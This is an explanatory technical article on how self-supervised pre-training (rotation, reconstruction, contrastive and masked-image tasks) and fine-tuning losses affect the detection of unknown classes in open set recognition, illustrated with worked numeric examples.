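# Self-supervised pre-training and the detection of unknown classes: when it helps and when it hurts

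## What does it mean to detect an unknown class, and how is it scored?

An image classifier is a neural network that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. The inputs it receives after training may not belong to any of them. *Learning a Neural-network-based Representation for Open Set Recognition* (Hassen and Chan, 2018) gives the example of a network trained to tell cats from dogs that receives a picture of a fox. The network can only label it "cat" or "dog". Malware classifiers have the same problem, because new families of malware appear regularly.

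The cause lies in the last layer of the network. For an input, the network computes one score per known class, v₁ to v_K, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

P(class j) = exp(v_j) / [exp(v₁) + … + exp(v_K)]

The probabilities add up to 1 over the known classes, so none is left for an unknown class. They also depend only on the differences between the classes' scores. With two classes, scores of 2 and 0 give the first class a probability of 88%, and so do scores of −5 and −7, even though the second pair reflects a weak response to both classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and it gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91%.

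### Open set recognition and out-of-distribution detection

A known class has labelled examples in the training set. An unknown class appears only at test time. Open set recognition (OSR) is the task of classifying inputs from known classes while rejecting inputs from unknown ones. Jia (2022), in *Representation Learning for Open Set Recognition and Novel Category Discovery*, describes a system that learns to recognise dogs and cats and later receives chickens and ducks as well. It should still classify the dogs and cats, and it should mark the chickens and ducks as unknown without having to tell them apart.

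Classification with a reject option is an older, similar technique. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018) explain in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* that it still assumes every input belongs to a known class and rejects only low-confidence cases. An open set recognition system must also reject inputs from unknown classes that an ordinary classifier would label with high confidence.

Geng and colleagues trace the formal definition of OSR to Scheirer and colleagues, who called the region far from all training data "open space". A classifier's open space risk is the fraction of its accepted region that lies in open space. A classifier could keep this risk low by rejecting nearly everything, so the goal in the definition is to minimize the sum of open space risk and training error, with a constant that sets the balance between them.

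Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the broader task of flagging inputs that do not come from the training distribution, whether or not they belong to a new class. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car whose vision system has learned to recognise cars by day. A bicycle is a new class, which researchers call semantic shift. A car at night is a known class under unfamiliar conditions, which they call covariate shift. Open-set recognition (OSR) deals with semantic shift, while OOD detection in the broad sense covers both.

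Usage of these terms is not settled, however. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that most OOD work on classification also looks for new classes, so the two fields study the same problem with different conventions. OSR researchers usually split a single dataset by class and avoid extra training data. OOD researchers take one dataset as known and other datasets as outliers, and some also train on collected outliers. Wang and colleagues ran methods from both fields on both kinds of benchmark and found that methods that did well on one kind tended to do well on the other, which supports the view that the fields are closely related.

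### Encoders, pre-training and pretext tasks

The encoder is the part of the network that turns an input into a short vector, called the input's representation. For instance, Jia and Chan (2021), in *Self-supervised Detransformation Autoencoder for Representation Learning in Open Set Recognition*, reduce a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels to six numbers. For OSR, inputs of one class should have representations close together, with plenty of room between the classes. The labels cover only the known classes, so where the representations of an unknown class fall depends on which features the encoder happened to learn from the known ones.

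Pre-training trains an encoder on another task before fine-tuning trains it on the labelled known classes. The encoder keeps its pre-trained weights at the start of fine-tuning, but the output layers for the first task are discarded. In self-supervised pre-training, the first task is a pretext task, whose targets come from the inputs themselves, so no one has to label the data. For example, a program rotates an image and the model predicts the angle. Researchers hope that such a task teaches the encoder features beyond the few that separate the known classes, and that these extra features help distinguish unknown inputs from known ones.

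### The centroid rule

Hassen proposed a simple way to turn representations into decisions, and Jia and Chan use it in their tests of pre-training.

1. After training, average the representations of each known class's training examples. The average is the class centroid, μ_i.
2. For an input with representation z, compute the squared distance to every centroid. The smallest of these, min ‖z − μ_i‖², is the outlier score.
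3. Compute the outlier score of every training example and take the 99th percentile as the threshold. This amounts to treating 1% of the training data as noise.
4. Reject an input whose score exceeds the threshold. Give any other input the most probable known class.

The class probability comes from a softmax over negative squared distances to the class centroids, P(class j) = exp(−‖z − μ_j‖²) / Σ exp(−‖z − μ_m‖²), so the nearest centroid is the most probable class. If the network has its own classification layer, such as one trained with cross-entropy (the standard classification loss), the probability comes from that layer instead. All classes share one threshold, which Hassen found consistently more accurate than a separate threshold for each class.

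Suppose there are two known classes with centroids (0,0) and (4,0), and the threshold is 2.25, which corresponds to a distance of 1.5.

| Representation | Squared distance to (0,0) | Squared distance to (4,0) | Outlier score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 2 | 10 | 2 | Accept as first class |
| (2,2) | 8 | 8 | 8 | Reject |
| (−3,0) | 9 | 49 | 9 | Reject |

The point (2,2) has a probability of 50% for each class, so a cut-off on probability would likely catch it too. The point (−3,0) is far from both centroids, but its probability for the first class is almost exactly 1 because the other centroid is so much further away, so only distance can be used to detect it.

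The rule accepts only inputs whose representations fall within a circle of radius 1.5 around a centroid, which keeps the accepted region small. However, it also accepts any unknown input whose representation falls inside a circle. Van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, argue more generally that no later processing can separate known and unknown inputs whose representations overlap. Pre-training can therefore help this rule only by changing where the encoder places inputs.

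### Maximum softmax probability and OpenMax

The usual baseline, from Hendrycks and Gimpel, needs no centroids. It takes the largest softmax probability and treats a low value as a sign of an outlier. This can work despite the 91% confidence on noise, because a detector only has to rank known inputs above outliers. Real digits tended to get even higher probabilities than noise, so the score helped separate the two even though it was useless as a measure of confidence. Ten years later, van den Bergh and colleagues still use this score, on a network trained with cross-entropy, as their baseline.

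OpenMax is the method OSR papers most often add for comparison. Bendale and Boult (2015) introduced it in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* as a replacement for softmax on a trained network. For each known class, OpenMax averages the class scores of the correctly classified training examples into a mean activation vector. It then fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances between those examples and their mean. At test time, the fitted distribution gives a probability that the input is an outlier for that class. OpenMax lowers the scores of the top-ranked classes accordingly and moves the amount removed to an additional "unknown" class. It rejects the input if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the highest probability is too low.

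Bendale and Boult tested this on 80,000 images: 50,000 from the 1,000 known classes of the ImageNet photograph collection, 15,000 from other classes, and 15,000 artificial images built to fool a network. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of them correctly than softmax with the best threshold, and 9,847 more than the plain network. It often failed on unknown classes that were fine-grained variants of known ones. Hassen objects that cross-entropy does not directly reward a network for gathering a class around its mean, so the distance that OpenMax measures plays no part in training. Hassen's ii loss is meant to fix this by acting on distances between representations. Triplet loss, introduced for face recognition, also acts on such distances.

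### Measuring detection

A detector that never rejects anything is 95% accurate on a test set with 5% unknown inputs. For this reason, most papers report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of unknown inputs flagged (the true positive rate) against the share of known inputs flagged by mistake (the false positive rate) at every threshold. The area equals the probability that a random unknown input gets a higher outlier score than a random known one. If two known inputs score 0.5 and 2, and two unknown inputs score 1 and 8, the unknown input scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. On the noise images mentioned above, the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel reached 0.90.

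Much of that area comes from thresholds that produce too many false alarms to be practical. If known inputs outnumber unknown ones by a hundred to one, a false positive rate of 30% produces at least thirty false alarms for each real detection. Hassen and, later, Jia and Chan therefore also report a partial AUROC, which counts only the area up to a false positive rate of 10%. Its maximum is 0.1. A detector at chance has equal true and false positive rates, so its area is a triangle of ½ × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005. Dividing a partial AUROC by 0.1 gives the average detection rate over this range, which is easier to read.

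Two results from Jia and Chan, both for networks trained with cross-entropy and no pre-training, illustrate the scale of these scores. On handwritten digits, the AUROC was 0.926 and the partial AUROC was 0.0765, an average detection rate of about 77%. On small photographs, the AUROC was 0.580 and the partial AUROC was 0.0070, an average detection rate of 7%, where chance would give 5%. OpenMax had a lower AUROC on the digits (0.914) and a higher one on the photographs (0.675), so neither method was better on both.

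AUROC doesn't account for the threshold chosen or whether accepted inputs get the right label, both of which matter in use. Closed-set accuracy, the accuracy on test inputs from known classes, measures labeling but not rejection. The F1 score reflects both. For one class it is 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of inputs given that label that belong to the class, and recall R is the share of the class's inputs that receive the label. Jia and Chan treat "unknown" as one more label and report F1 for the known classes, for the unknown class, and averaged over all the labels. With six known classes, the unknown class makes up only one seventh of that average, so the overall F1 can be fairly high even when rejection is poor.

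Openness describes how difficult the task is, at least by a count of classes. Jia and Chan compute it as

openness = 1 − √[2 × n_train / (n_test + n_target)]

where n_train is the number of known classes, n_test the number of classes in the test set, and n_target the number of labels the system must be able to give, with "unknown" as one of them. Six known classes out of ten give 1 − √(12/17), or about 16%. Two out of ten give about 45%. Geng and colleagues prefer a version that leaves "unknown" out of the count, which puts the six-of-ten case at about 13%, so openness figures from different papers are not always comparable.

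### Making unknown classes by holding them out

Nobody can collect examples of every class a system might meet, so researchers take a labelled dataset with N classes, train on K of them, and test on all N, as Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) describe in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Jia and Chan do this with three datasets of ten classes each: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs, which they convert to greyscale). They pick six classes at random as known and remove the other four from the training set. Results depend on which classes are known, so they draw three splits and train ten times on each. The benchmark collection *OpenOOD* (2022) includes similar six-and-four splits and larger ones, such as 20 known and 180 unknown classes from TinyImageNet.

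OOD benchmarks take their unknowns from whole other datasets instead. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) divides these into near-OOD sets, which contain unseen classes similar to the known ones, and far-OOD sets, whose content is very different, such as house numbers for a network trained on animals and vehicles. Held-out classes tend to be harder to detect, probably because images from one dataset share textures and other low-level statistics. Using the maximum softmax probability as the score, Wang and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.934 when CIFAR-10 was known and six other datasets supplied the outliers, against 0.889 on four benchmarks with new classes. In the networks they examined, the early layers responded similarly to held-out and known classes, and only later layers responded differently.

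Detection also depends on how closely the unknown classes resemble the known ones, which openness does not measure. On a benchmark of bird species, the same score fell from 0.881 for unknown species that differed clearly from the known ones to 0.794 for those that resembled them.

Results on small benchmarks can also fail to hold on large ones. Van den Bergh and colleagues studied methods that train on real images from additional classes as stand-ins for unknown ones. On small images, these methods beat the baseline by up to 5.9 percentage points on a combined measure of classification and rejection. On ImageNet classes that closely resembled the stand-ins, two of the three methods lost their advantage and often fell below the baseline. This result does not apply directly to pre-training on known classes alone, which uses no stand-ins, but it is a reason to be cautious about results from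 digits and other small images.

A held-out class is unknown only if the encoder has not already learned from it, and a large outside dataset used for pre-training may well contain the classes that the benchmark holds out. Van den Bergh and colleagues trained all their networks from scratch partly to rule out this leakage.

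## How do transformation and reconstruction tasks train an encoder without labels?

Once a program has made the targets for a pretext task, the training is ordinary supervised learning (Uelwer, Robine and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning*). The encoder f turns an image x into a representation z = f(x), and a second network g, needed only during pre-training, predicts the target from z. Training adjusts both networks to reduce a loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the targets.

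A classifier that can tell cats from dogs by the snout alone can ignore fur colour and tail shape, which might have distinguished a fox. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection*, argue that classification encourages such shortcuts, while rebuilding an image requires knowledge of what the images are like. However, every pretext task also lets the encoder discard information that doesn't affect the task's loss, and that information differs from task to task.

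### Rebuilding the image

In an autoencoder, the target is the input image itself. The second network is a decoder, which turns the representation back into an image. For n training images the loss is

L_AE = (1/n) Σ ‖x_i − g(f(x_i))‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared differences over all pixels.

If the representation had as many numbers as the image has pixels, the network could copy its input. The usual remedy is a bottleneck, a representation much smaller than the input. Jia and Chan pad their digit and clothing images to 32 by 32, or 1,024 pixels. Their encoder reduces these pixels to a representation of six numbers, using two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, followed by two fully connected layers of 256 and 128 units. The decoder has the same layers in reverse order. Jia and Chan use this encoder for every pretext task they compare on these images,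 so network size does not explain differences between the tasks.

Six numbers cannot describe 1,024 pixels exactly, and an encoder reduces squared error most by capturing whatever changes the most pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, getting 1,000 background pixels wrong by 0.1 each adds 10 to the error, while getting a four-pixel eye completely wrong adds at most 4. An encoder with one number left therefore reduces the error more by using it for the background than for the eye.

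*Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (2024) tested how far this bias works against recognition. It split small photographs into components that explain most of the variation in pixel values and components that explain little of it, then trained a classifier on each. The low-variance components were much more useful for classification than the high-variance ones, which matter most for reconstruction. A deep autoencoder learned the high-variance components first and the features most useful for recognition last, long after its reconstructions looked good. An autoencoder may therefore keep a lot of information that labels would not require, but much of it is likely to be coarse. Unknown classes that differ from known ones only in small details could still receive the same representation.

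### Repairing a damaged image

The denoising autoencoder makes copying useless by damaging the input. Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008), in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, set a fixed share of the pixels, chosen at random, to zero and train the network to rebuild the undamaged image. With x̃_i for the damaged copy of x_i, the loss is

L_DAE = (1/n) Σ ‖x_i − g(f(x̃_i))‖²

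Vincent and colleagues used a cross-entropy between pixel values instead of the squared error, but the principle is the same. The method does not need a bottleneck, since a perfect copy of the input would still have the holes in it. To fill them, the network has to learn how pixels depend on each other. Vincent et al. (2010), in *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders*, found that a network trained this way developed detectors for edges in photographs and for pen strokes in digits, which ordinary autoencoders did not.

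Learning to repair damaged images may make unknown classes harder to detect. Vincent and colleagues describe the training images as lying near a thin surface in the space of all possible images. Damage moves an image off the surface, and the network learns to bring it back. In the limit, they write, it should map even distant points to a small region near the surface. An image from an unknown class may also be a distant point, and a network that treats it as a damaged known image would give it a representation close to the known ones. Whether this happens in practice depends on how far the training generalises and how fine-tuning later changes the network.

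Masked image modelling is a denoising task on a larger scale. The masked autoencoder (MAE) of He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, works as follows:

1. Cut the image into patches, 196 in their standard setting, and hide a random 75% of them.
2. Give the encoder the 49 visible patches and their positions. The encoder is a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches.
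3. Insert a placeholder at the position of every hidden patch and pass the full set to a small decoder, which predicts the missing pixels.
4. Compute the mean squared error on the hidden patches only, and update both networks.
5. After pre-training, discard the decoder and give the encoder whole images.

The high share of hidden patches matters because neighbouring patches resemble each other. A network can fill a single gap by extending the lines and textures around it, without learning what the object is. He et al. measured the effect with linear probing, which trains only a final linear layer on top of the frozen encoder. Accuracy on ImageNet rose steadily from 54.6% to 73.5% as they increased the hidden share of the image to 75%. When they fine-tuned the whole network instead, hiding anywhere from 40% to 80% of the image worked well.

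They found the same pattern for the decoder. Linear probing gave 65.5% accuracy with a one-block decoder and 73.5% with an eight-block decoder. They attribute this to the last layers of an autoencoder specialising in producing pixels. If the decoder is too shallow to do this, the last layers of the encoder have to, and the encoder's output becomes less useful for recognition. After fine-tuning, the two versions were nearly equal, at 84.8% and 84.9%. Fine-tuning can evidently correct an encoder whose last layers suit the wrong task, at least when measured by accuracy on known classes.

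A masked model need not predict pixels. In *BEiT* (2021), a separate program first assigns each patch a visual token, which is an entry from a fixed vocabulary. The network sees the image with about 40% of its patches masked, in blocks, and predicts the tokens of the masked patches with a softmax. Its loss is

L_MIM = −Σ log p(token_i | masked image)

summed over the masked patches. Any detail that the tokens don't record has no effect on this loss, so the encoder can drop it. The pixel version has a different blind spot. Where the visible patches allow several completions, the squared error is lowest for their average, and the encoder gains nothing from details that the rest of the image does not help to predict.

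### Predicting the rotation

RotNet needs no decoder. Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, turn each image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and train a classifier to name the angle. If x_t is the copy with rotation t and p_t is the probability that the network gives to the correct angle, the loss for one image is the average cross-entropy over its four copies:

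L_Rot = −¼ Σ log p_t(x_t)

Rotations by multiples of 90 degrees are practical because a program can produce them by flipping and transposing the grid of pixels, which leaves no artefacts. Resizing an image leaves small artefacts, and a network could learn to detect those instead of learning from the content. People also tend to photograph things upright, so the correct rotation angle is usually clear. Gidaris and colleagues name pictures that show only round objects as the exception.

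*Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations* argues that a network can hardly predict an image's rotation without finding the main object, recognising its type and knowing how such objects usually stand. As evidence, it shows that the network responds most strongly to eyes, noses, tails and heads, much like a network trained on labels. Such features could well help with unknown classes, since an animal absent from training, such as a fox, has them too. But the argument is probably too strong, because in many outdoor photographs the position of the sky would reveal the rotation, whatever the object. The task also does little to make the encoder keep features that look the same at every angle, such as an object's colour or an even texture, because they contribute little to the prediction.

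The encoder's last layers also become specific to the pre-training task. Gidaris and colleagues trained a network of five blocks to predict rotations on CIFAR-10, then trained object classifiers on the features from each block. Accuracy was 85% for the first block, 90% for the second, 87% for the third, 75% for the fourth and 50% for the fifth. Jia and Chan's version of RotNet takes its six-number representation from directly before the rotation classifier, where this specialisation is presumably strongest, so fine-tuning starts from features better suited to predicting rotations than to recognising objects.

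### Undoing the rotation

The detransformation autoencoder (DTAE), which Jia and Chan designed for open set recognition, combines rotation with reconstruction. For every training image, the procedure is:

1. Make four copies x_0 to x_3, rotated by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees.
2. Encode each copy separately into six numbers.
3. Decode each representation into an image.
4. Compare all four outputs with the original, upright image and update the encoder and decoder.

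Over N images, with x_it for copy t of image i, the loss is

L_DTAE = ½ Σ_t Σ_i ‖x_i − g(f(x_it))‖²

The factor ½ only rescales the loss. One of the four copies is the unrotated image, so a quarter of the task is plain autoencoding. For the other copies, the network must in effect work out the angle and then undo the rotation. Unlike zeroing pixels, rotation keeps every pixel of the answer somewhere in the input. The additional copies and the decoder lengthen pre-training. On the digits, it took 137 seconds, compared with 75 for the plain autoencoder and 132 for RotNet.

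Jia and Chan expect this training to order inputs usefully by similarity. For example, the representation of a cat picture should be closest to that of a rotated copy, less close to that of a picture of another cat, and least close to that of a picture of a dog. Known inputs would then form compact groups, leaving more room outside them for unknown inputs.

The loss gives some support to the first part of this ordering. The decoder must produce the same picture from the first cat and its rotated copy, and the easiest way to do so with only six numbers is to give both nearly the same representation. This is not guaranteed, because a decoder can also map two different representations to one image. The second part, that two cats should be closer than a cat and a dog, does not follow from the loss, which compares pixels and contains no classes. Jia and Chan reason that a representation rich enough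 to rebuild an image will be more similar within a class than between classes. That holds where members of a class have similar pixels, which is more plausible for centred trousers on a black background than for cats in different poses.

To find out whether undoing the rotation matters, Jia and Chan also trained a version without it, which they call TAE. It receives the same four copies, but the target is the rotated copy itself:

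L_TAE = ½ Σ_t Σ_i ‖x_it − g(f(x_it))‖²

TAE amounts to a plain autoencoder trained on four times as many images. Its representation has to use some of its six numbers to encode the angle, since the decoder must draw the image at that angle. DTAE and TAE have the same inputs and network, so a difference between their results comes from the choice of target. A difference between TAE and the plain autoencoder comes from the rotated inputs.

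### When a rotated image equals another image

DTAE assumes that the network can identify the original image from a rotated copy. An example with two equally common images of 2 by 2 pixels shows what happens when it can't. Image A has a bright pixel (value 1) at the top left, image B has one at the top right, and all other pixels are 0.

Turning A clockwise by 90 degrees gives B, and turning B clockwise by 270 degrees gives A. Across all rotations, the bright pixel appears equally often in each corner, and in each corner it comes equally often from A and B. When the network receives an image with a bright top-left pixel, the correct output is therefore equally likely to be A or B. The best output under squared error is the average of the two, with 0.5 in both top pixels. Its error is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 whichever image was correct.

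The same holds for the other three corners, so the best output never depends on the input. An encoder that gives every image the same representation reaches the lowest possible loss, and learning to tell A from B would not reduce it. The other tasks do not have this problem. The table gives the average loss per input, without the factor ½. The denoising autoencoder here blanks one of the four pixels at random.

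| Task | Loss if all inputs get the same representation | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.5 | 0 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| TAE | 0.75 | 0 |
| RotNet (cross-entropy) | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| DTAE | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A bright top-left pixel means either image A upright or image B rotated by 270 degrees, so RotNet can't predict the angle with certainty. It can still rule out 90 and 180 degrees, but to do so its encoder must capture where the bright pixel is. An encoder that does this well will represent A and B differently.

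Real images are seldom this ambiguous, but handwritten 6s and 9s come close. A round object looks the same in all four rotated copies, so RotNet cannot predict the rotation, but DTAE can reconstruct the object easily because the input already looks like the target. DTAE has trouble only when a rotated copy of one image looks like a different image.

The case is worse for detection when A belongs to a known class and B to an unknown one, so that only A is in the training set. Pre-training then includes A in all four orientations, one of which is identical to B, and sets the same target for all of them. The encoder learns to treat B as a rotated A, so it will tend to place the unknown image where it places the known one. The loss does not reveal this problem, because it can still fall to zero.

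### Matching views without rebuilding them

Other methods train the encoder to give matching representations to altered copies, or views, of the same image, without a decoder. An encoder can do this trivially by giving the same output for every image. Uelwer and colleagues call this failure representation collapse, and the methods differ mainly in how they prevent it.

Barlow Twins, from Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, prevents it with correlations. The method produces two distorted views of every image in a batch and passes both through the same network. It then computes C_ij, the correlation across the batch between output i for the first view and output j for the second. The loss is

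L_BT = Σ_i (1 − C_ii)² + λ Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} C_ij²

The first term is smallest when each output agrees across the two views. A constant output doesn't minimize it, because a constant has no correlation with anything. The second term is smallest when different outputs are uncorrelated, so that each one carries separate information. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms, and Zbontar and colleagues found that 0.005 worked best. Both terms were necessary. With shorter training, linear probing on ImageNet gave 71.4% accuracy with both terms, 57.3% with the first alone and 0.1%, which is chance, with the second alone.

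Contrastive learning prevents collapse by pushing different images apart. The best-known version is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced. From a batch of N images it makes 2N views. For a view i, the other view j of the same image is the positive example, and the remaining 2(N − 1) views are negative examples. If s_ij is the cosine similarity between the outputs for i and j, the loss for the pair is

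ℓ_ij = −log [ exp(s_ij/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(s_ik/τ) ]

where the constant τ controls how strongly the most similar negatives count. This is a softmax classifier whose task is to pick the partner of view i out of the batch. With 4,096 images in a batch, it must pick one view out of 8,191. To succeed, the encoder needs features that identify single images, which is far more than class labels demand, and that is a reason to expect some of them to expose unknown classes. The loss has no access to labels, however, and pushes two cats apart just as it pushes apart a cat and a truck. Fine-tuning has to bring the cats together again.

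With both methods, the information the encoder discards depends on the distortions the researcher chooses. Zbontar and colleagues describe the aim of Barlow Twins as keeping as much information as possible about the image and as little as possible about the distortion. If the distortions alter colour, the loss is lower when the outputs don't vary with colour, so an unknown class that differs from a known one mainly in colour becomes harder to detect.

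Chen and colleagues measured this loss of information in SimCLR, which passes the representation through a small additional network, the projection head, and applies the loss to the head's output. Researchers discard the head after training. When the distortions included random rotations, a classifier predicted the rotation angle with 67.6% accuracy from the representation but 25.6% from the head's output, where guessing gives 25%. The head had removed nearly all information about the rotation, so discarding the last stage of a pre-trained network can save information that the pretext task would have removed.

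Jia and Chan adapted Barlow Twins for their comparisons by using rotations as the distortions and correlating each rotated view with the original. They also applied it to a representation of six numbers, whereas Zbontar and colleagues used 8,192 outputs and found that the method benefits strongly from very high-dimensional outputs. The comparisons may therefore understate how well Barlow Twins can perform.

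### Feature decoupling

RotNet needs the angle in its representation, while DTAE works best without it. Jia and Chan (2022), in *Feature Decoupling in Self-supervised Representation Learning for Open Set Recognition*, train one encoder on both tasks and give each its own part of the representation. The encoder outputs nine numbers. Six are content features, z^c, and feed a decoder g^c that rebuilds the upright image. Three are transformation features, z^t, and feed a classifier g^t that predicts the rotation. For one image x with M rotated copies x_j, the content loss is that of DTAE:

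L_content = ½ Σ_j ‖x − g^c(z_j^c)‖²

The transformation loss for copy j is that of RotNet:

L_transformation = −log p_j(g^t(z_j^t))

Training proceeds as follows:

1. Set the weights of the encoder, the decoder and the rotation classifier at random.
2. Apply every transformation j to the training images and store each result x_j with its label j.
3. In each pass over the data, and for each transformation, encode x_j into z_j = [z_j^c, z_j^t].
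4. Rebuild the original image from z_j^c, and update the encoder and the decoder to reduce L_content.
5. Predict j from z_j^t, and update the encoder and the rotation classifier to reduce L_transformation.
6. After the last pass, discard the decoder, the rotation classifier and the three transformation features.

Fine-tuning then uses only upright images, and only the six content features are used to compute the fine-tuning loss, the class centroids and the outlier score. Rotation makes no sense for malware, so Jia and Chan apply the same scheme to graphs of function calls and transform the graphs instead.

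The three transformation features are meant to capture the angle, leaving the other six for content. Jia and Chan suggest that learning the two separately gives better content features than a task that removes the angle only implicitly, as DTAE does. The losses encourage this separation but don't enforce it, because no term penalises content features that also carry the angle, or transformation features that also carry content. In a later version of *Feature Decoupling*, Jia and Chan report that they tried several combinations of sizes and that six content features and three transformation features performed better across their datasets.

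The later version also compares the method with earlier work by Feng and colleagues, who directly made the representations of rotated copies agree and needed additional terms to prevent degenerate solutions. Jia and Chan argue that their content features cannot degenerate, because the decoder must rebuild the original image from them. This is true as long as the original can be worked out from the rotated copy, which is not possible with the two four-pixel images. The content features could stay constant without increasing the reconstruction error, while the transformation features would record the position of the bright pixel, the only difference between A and B. Step 6 would then discard the only useful part of the representation.

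Some of that information would remain in the encoder, because its earlier layers serve both tasks and still compute the position of the bright pixel. If A and B are both known classes, fine-tuning with labels can restore the position to the content features. If B is unknown, the labels can do this only if the position also separates A from another known class.

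## What do the fine-tuning losses do to pre-trained features?

Pre-training alone does not prepare an encoder for the centroid rule. Hassen trained a plain autoencoder on six known digits and encoded all ten. The known classes overlapped, and the unknown digits landed in roughly the same area. Separating the classes requires labels, which are introduced during fine-tuning. For cross-entropy, Jia and Chan replace the decoder with a new layer that has one output per known class. Triplet loss and ii loss need no such layer because they act on the representations directly. Fine-tuning on the unrotated images and their labels then changes the whole encoder, unlike linear probing, which leaves it fixed. The fine-tuning loss does not include the pretext task, so pre-training can affect the result only through the initial weights. It can therefore help only to the extent that the fine-tuning loss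 allows different initial weights to lead to different final networks.

### Cross-entropy

The new layer computes a score for each class from the representation z, v_j = w_j · z + b_j, where training sets the weights w_j and b_j. With P the softmax probability and y_i the correct class of image i, the loss for N images is

L_CE = −(1/N) Σ log P(class y_i)

Cross-entropy loss falls when the correct class's score rises relative to the others. It doesn't include the distance between representations, so moving the representation z leaves the loss unchanged if the differences between scores stay the same. In Jia and Chan's networks, which have six known classes and six numbers in the representation, z can always move this way in at least one direction, because the differences between six weight vectors span at most five dimensions. The centroid rule, however, counts distance in every direction,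 including this one.

### Triplet loss

Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, used triplet loss to recognise faces, including those of people absent from training. Each triplet consists of an anchor a, a positive example p of the same class and a negative example n of another class. The loss is

L_triplet = Σ max(0, ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + α)

The triplet loss requires the positive to be closer to the anchor than the negative is, by at least the margin α in squared distance. Once a triplet meets this condition, it adds nothing to the loss, however far apart the anchor and the positive still are. Schroff and colleagues intended this, arguing that images of one person's face, which vary with pose and lighting, need not all map to a single point as long as other people's faces stay further away.

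Most triplets soon meet the condition, so the choice of triplets matters. Always choosing the closest negative can make the network give every image the same representation early in training. Schroff and colleagues avoided this by choosing negatives that were further away than the positive but still within the margin.

### The ii loss

Hassen's loss, short for intra-inter loss, measures compactness and separation directly:

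spread = (1/N) Σ_j Σ_{i in class j} ‖μ_j − z_i‖²

separation = min ‖μ_m − μ_n‖² over all pairs of different classes

L_ii = spread − separation

Suppose the representation is a single number, class A has members at 0 and 2, and class B has members at 5 and 7. The centroids are 1 and 6. Every member is 1 away from its centroid, so the spread is 1. The separation is 5² = 25, and the loss is 1 − 25 = −24.

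Hassen uses the closest pair of centroids because, in an average over all pairs, one very distant pair would hide two classes that nearly touch. The loss depends more on separation than on compactness. In the example, shrinking both classes to points would lower the loss by only 1, while moving the centroids from 5 to 6 apart would lower it by 11. Doubling every feature value would lower the loss from −24 to −96 without making the classes any easier to tell apart. In Hassen's experiments, the separation kept growing until batch normalisation, which fixes the mean and variance of a layer's outputs, bounded it.

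### The three losses compared

Adding a second coordinate shows how the losses differ. The table keeps class B at (5,0) and (7,0) and moves the two members of A apart along the second coordinate, which leaves A's centroid at (1,0). The cross-entropy column assumes a classification layer that uses only the first coordinate, with v_B − v_A = 2(z₁ − 3.5). The triplet column sums the loss over all eight possible triplets, with a margin of 0.2 as in *FaceNet*.

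| Members of class A | Cross-entropy | Triplet loss | ii loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) and (2,0) | 0.025 | 0 | −24 |
| (0,1) and (2,−1) | 0.025 | 0 | −23.5 |
| (0,3) and (2,−3) | 0.025 | 34.6 | −19.5 |

Cross-entropy does not change with either movement, triplet loss changes only with the large one, and ii loss changes with both. An unknown input at (3.5, 0), halfway between the centroids, has an outlier score of 2.5² = 6.25. When A's members are at (0, 1) and (2, −1), their scores are 2, so a threshold between 2 and 6.25 accepts them and rejects the unknown input. When they are at (0, 3) and (2, −3), their scores are 10, and a threshold high enough to accept them also accepts the unknown input.

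Hassen compared cross-entropy and ii loss on networks without pre-training. Replacing cross-entropy with ii loss raised the AUROC from 0.928 to 0.959 on handwritten digits, from 0.914 to 0.939 on Windows malware, and from 0.776 to 0.856 on Android malware. Better classification doesn't explain the difference, because with all ten digits known, the network trained with ii loss was slightly less accurate (99.31% against 99.42%).

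### Why cross-entropy may leave more to improve

These properties suggest that pre-training should improve detection more when fine-tuning uses cross-entropy than when it uses ii loss. When several arrangements of the representations give the same cross-entropy, the starting weights largely determine which one the network reaches. A pretext task that places similar images close together could therefore lead to more compact classes than random weights would. The ii loss compacts the classes from either starting point, so pre-training should matter less. The benefit with triplet loss should fall somewhere in between, because that loss stops acting once the margin is met.

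There are reasons to doubt this. Cross-entropy often produces compact classes, though its formula does not require them. In long training, the representations of each class tend to contract towards their mean, an effect called neural collapse. Detection also needs unknown inputs to fall outside the known clusters. If ii loss gathers the known classes using features that an unknown class shares, the unknown inputs will end up inside the clusters, and richer pre-trained features might help in that case too.

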